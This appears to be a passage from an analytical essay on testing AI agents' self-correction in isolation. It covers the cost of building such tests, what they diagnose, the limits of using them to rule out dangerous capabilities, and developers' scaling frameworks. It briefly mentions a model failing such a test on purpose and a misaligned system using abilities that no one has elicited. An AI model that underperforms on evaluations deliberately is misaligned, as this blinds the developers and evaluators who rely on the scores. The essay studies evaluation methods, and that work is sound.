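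Finding suitable errors takes much more work. The 129 checkpoints in SecondChance, 57 of which have a known fix, took 4,568 attempts to produce. At that rate, 385 fixable errors would take about 31,000 attempts. The real number would probably be lower, because the researchers took at most two checkpoints from any task and left most of the suspicious changes unused. But a larger set would also need more tasks, and the 129 checkpoints already cover 102 tasks.

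People then have to check the errors. For *CUADebug*, two annotators independently examined each of 204 failed runs, recording the step where the failure began, the type of error, the evidence and a possible correction. They chose the same step in 85.8% of cases and resolved the rest by discussion. Checking 385 cases this way would require 770 readings and, at the same rate of agreement, leave about 55 disagreements. If each reading took 15 minutes, the annotators would spend about 190 hours before discussing any disagreements.

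A larger cost is checking whether the score predicts gains from scaffolding, which remains untested. A study of 30 models on 200 tasks in four scaffolds would take 24,000 full runs, about as many as testing eight models in eight scaffolds with 385 tasks each. The isolated test would therefore save effort overall only if its results stayed valid for more than about eight later models. The claim that it costs less is reasonable if evaluators can reuse a finished test many times, but doubtful if they have to rebuild and validate it for each generation of models.

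### Finding which part of correction fails

The accuracy an evaluator needs depends on how the score will be used. A developer trying to improve an agent can learn a lot from a small test, because the differences between conditions are often large. GPT-5.5 corrected τ²-bench errors almost only when it had a plan, which suggests using a scaffold that detects errors and explains how to repair them. Llama-3.3-70B corrected even more of them with a plan but completed no recoveries there, so better error detection would probably do little for it unless the developer also improved its ability to finish the task.

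Dokme and colleagues gave ten open-weight models on BFCL the exact commands for the repair. Compared with the ordinary plan, this raised the correction rate by 14.4 points but complete recoveries by only 3.3, an increase that could be due to chance. Many of these models evidently faced some obstacle besides not knowing how to make the repair.

Correction rates also varied by type of error. With a plan, the models corrected unwanted changes outside the request in 57 of 156 runs on fixable BFCL errors, but corrected wrong values in only 2 of 24. The wrong-value result is tentative because it comes from just two checkpoints, and more cases are needed.

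The best-supported use of an isolated test is to diagnose problems and guide changes to the scaffold. If the diagnosis is wrong, the developer will usually find out when the change doesn't help.

### Tracking successive models

An isolated test can also show whether self-correction is improving from one model to the next. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a paper on CUA-Recovery, concludes that "strong performance does not imply reliable recovery", so a general capability score can't replace the isolated test.

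A comparison of two models is most precise when both face the same errors. Measuring the difference between them to within 5 points takes about 770 errors per model if they face separate sets, but about 460 if they face the same set and get different results on 30% of it. The prompts, tools and step limits also have to stay fixed.

The choice of domain and level of help can still change how large the improvement looks. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, plan-assisted corrections rose from 29 to 49 out of 54 on τ²-bench, but from 39 to 42 out of 57 on BFCL. GPT-6.1-sol has little room left to improve on τ²-bench, so the evaluator would have to add harder errors to track its successors. Running both the old and new sets on several models would help keep a change of test from being mistaken for a change in ability.

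A model's name may not identify a fixed model. Dokme and colleagues accessed GPT-5.5 as a dated version but GPT-6.1-sol through a general name, which the provider could later assign to a different version. Evaluators need dated versions to distinguish improvements in the model from changes in the test.

### Deciding when to test more fully

A developer could give every model the short test and run full scaffold tests only on those that score highly. How much effort this saves depends on how well the score predicts a model's gain from better scaffolds. Suppose the developer wants to find the 20% of models that would gain most, and is willing to miss 5% of that group. If scores and gains follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, the developer has to fully test about 61% of all models. At a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to about 78%.

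The saving is therefore modest, even if the correlation is fairly strong. A developer that already tests every major release in full scaffolds would gain almost nothing from the short test. It makes more sense for the many intermediate versions produced during training, which often get no agent testing at all. If the score rises, the developer can run a full test earlier than planned. Any full test already due still goes ahead if the score is low.

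### Ruling out a dangerous capability

A low self-correction score is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, no matter how many errors the evaluator tests. If a model corrected none of 385 independent errors, the evaluator could be 95% confident that its true correction rate under those conditions was below 1%. But a scaffold can raise that rate by helping the model find its errors. Suppose a model notices 10% of its errors and repairs 80% of the ones it knows about. Alone, it corrects 8% of its errors. If a test suite independently catches 90% of the errors and reports them to the model, the system corrects about 73%. A second model or a person could also find errors and report them.

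Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that capability tests can establish only a lower limit on what a model can do. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software vulnerability. In a scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Barnett and Thiergart don't say how much of the gain came from correcting errors, so a self-correction test might not have predicted it. Still, such a large gain is a strong reason not to treat a low score as an upper limit.

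A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Hubinger's post similarly objected that, to rule out misuse, testers would need elicitation methods as effective as any that people develop later. Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for risks from autonomous systems. With misuse, evaluators only have to match what other people can get out of the model, but a misaligned system might use abilities that no person has managed to elicit.

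A model could also fail the test on purpose. Hubinger proposes fine-tuning to address this, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might work for abilities where people can supply training examples. People can easily write examples of corrected errors, but models trained on inserted errors have failed to learn to correct their own. A model that still scores badly after such training may therefore just have had the wrong examples.

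### Separating fixable failures from real limits

METR published guidelines in 2024 for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation. Evaluators begin with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold available, then look at why the agent still fails:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any task. METR's examples include an agent that submits its answer without checking it, although it has plenty of budget left.
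- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks but causes problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes.

The evaluators try to fix these failures on a development set of tasks, then run a separate test set. If a spurious failure appears in the test set, they can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures that they couldn't fix on the development set still count as failures.

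Failures of self-correction can belong to any of these groups. If a model corrects its error as soon as the word "Wait" appears, the failure seems spurious, so an evaluator should score the model close to its best rate rather than its default rate. If the same word also makes the model spoil correct steps, the failure is a tradeoff. If a model can't repair an error even after a clear explanation, the failure is probably real. Recording these cases separately would be more useful for a safety decision than a single correction rate.

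METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way when it wrote its guidelines, and it calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The guidelines aim for moderate effort, so they don't cover everything a well-resourced attacker might achieve. Their most useful check for ruling out a capability is to have another team try to improve substantially on the reported score. If that team succeeds quickly, the original score was a poor estimate of what outsiders could do.

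### The threshold proposal

A developer applying the self-correction threshold that Hubinger suggested would first have to decide which score to use. Unaided correction would be a poor choice, because GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B would both have scored zero on the repeated τ²-bench errors. The researchers who wrote the plans in that experiment already knew what was wrong, so the plan-assisted rates are probably higher than most scaffolds could achieve. A cautious developer could use the highest rate the model reaches with help that a real scaffold could supply, such as test results or criticism from another model.

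No single correction rate is a sensible threshold for every model. Suppose the developer is concerned about a dangerous 200-step task and wants to act before a model can complete it half the time. If there are no false revisions and the agent repairs errors promptly, a model that makes errors on 2% of steps reaches that point when it corrects 83% of them. A model with a 1% error rate reaches it when it corrects 65%, and one with an error rate of about 0.35% reaches it without correcting any. The threshold should therefore apply to the rate of uncorrected errors per step. To measure that rate, the developer has to watch the model carry out similar tasks, which brings back much of the end-to-end testing that the proposal was meant to reduce.

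The threshold also needs a margin for sampling error. If a model corrects 60% of 385 independent errors, the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is about 55% to 65%, and the developer should compare the upper end with the threshold. A further margin is needed because better scaffolds may raise the rate, but nobody can yet estimate well how large that margin should be.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer would deploy it only with scaffolds tested in advance. The developer's partners would have to report changes to their scaffolds, since a new tool or a second model could make the earlier results obsolete. This restriction would be very costly for a company that sells general access to its models, because its customers write their own scaffolds. Most of the strongest current models would also probably cross a cautious threshold. For example, GPT-6.1-sol corrected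 91% of the repeated τ²-bench errors with a plan. Once nearly every new model crosses the threshold, the self-correction test no longer helps the developer decide which models need full testing.

The proposal also depends on models crossing the threshold before they become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart question this assumption for all such precursor abilities. The dangerous capability may follow the precursor by less than the time between tests, or one improvement in training may produce both. A model could even become dangerous before crossing the threshold if it makes very few errors or has a scaffold that finds them. Unaided correction rose sharply between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, which shows how much the score can change between two tested models.

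Releasing a model's weights openly weakens the proposal further. Anyone with the weights can build a new scaffold, train the model to correct its errors, or alter its internal activity, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Barnett and Thiergart write that attackers are then "on essentially the same footing as the evaluators". The developer can no longer restrict deployment to scaffolds it has tested, so before release it has to rule out dangerous gains from every later scaffold, which is the use for which the isolated test is weakest. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a model that the developer meant to keep in-house.

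### Current developer frameworks

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have adopted a self-correction threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, but none specifically on self-correction. Commenting on an earlier version, Hubinger pointed to two thresholds for the company's next level of protections, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and AI R&D-4 (AI research). Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it.

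An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. A self-correction score could help Anthropic judge that distance. If a model narrowly failed a test of AI research but often repaired its work after a clear signal of an error, Anthropic would have reason to assume that the model could pass with a better scaffold.

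OpenAI also organises its thresholds by type of harm. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. Self-improvement differs from self-correction. The *Preparedness Framework* describes self-improvement as an ability that could unlock new capabilities faster and make AI harder for people to control. The closest match to self-correction is probably long-range autonomy, one of the areas where OpenAI is still developing threat models and evaluations.

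According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the 2025 revision, a model with High cyber capability requires security controls, and deploying it externally also requires safeguards against misuse. These measures can apply regardless of the scaffold users build, so they are more practical for general access than approving each scaffold in advance.

Barnett and Thiergart report that Google DeepMind's original framework, like Anthropic's, relied on a safety buffer between early warning signs and dangerous capabilities. This doesn't show whether Google DeepMind has ever used self-correction as one of those signs.

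In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, citing test results and expert assessments. Under this approach, a developer strengthens its protections when it can't show that a capability is absent, without waiting for proof that it is present. A self-correction test is useful here as one piece of evidence, because a high score would make it harder to rule out a dangerous capability. A low score alone would not be enough to relax the protections.
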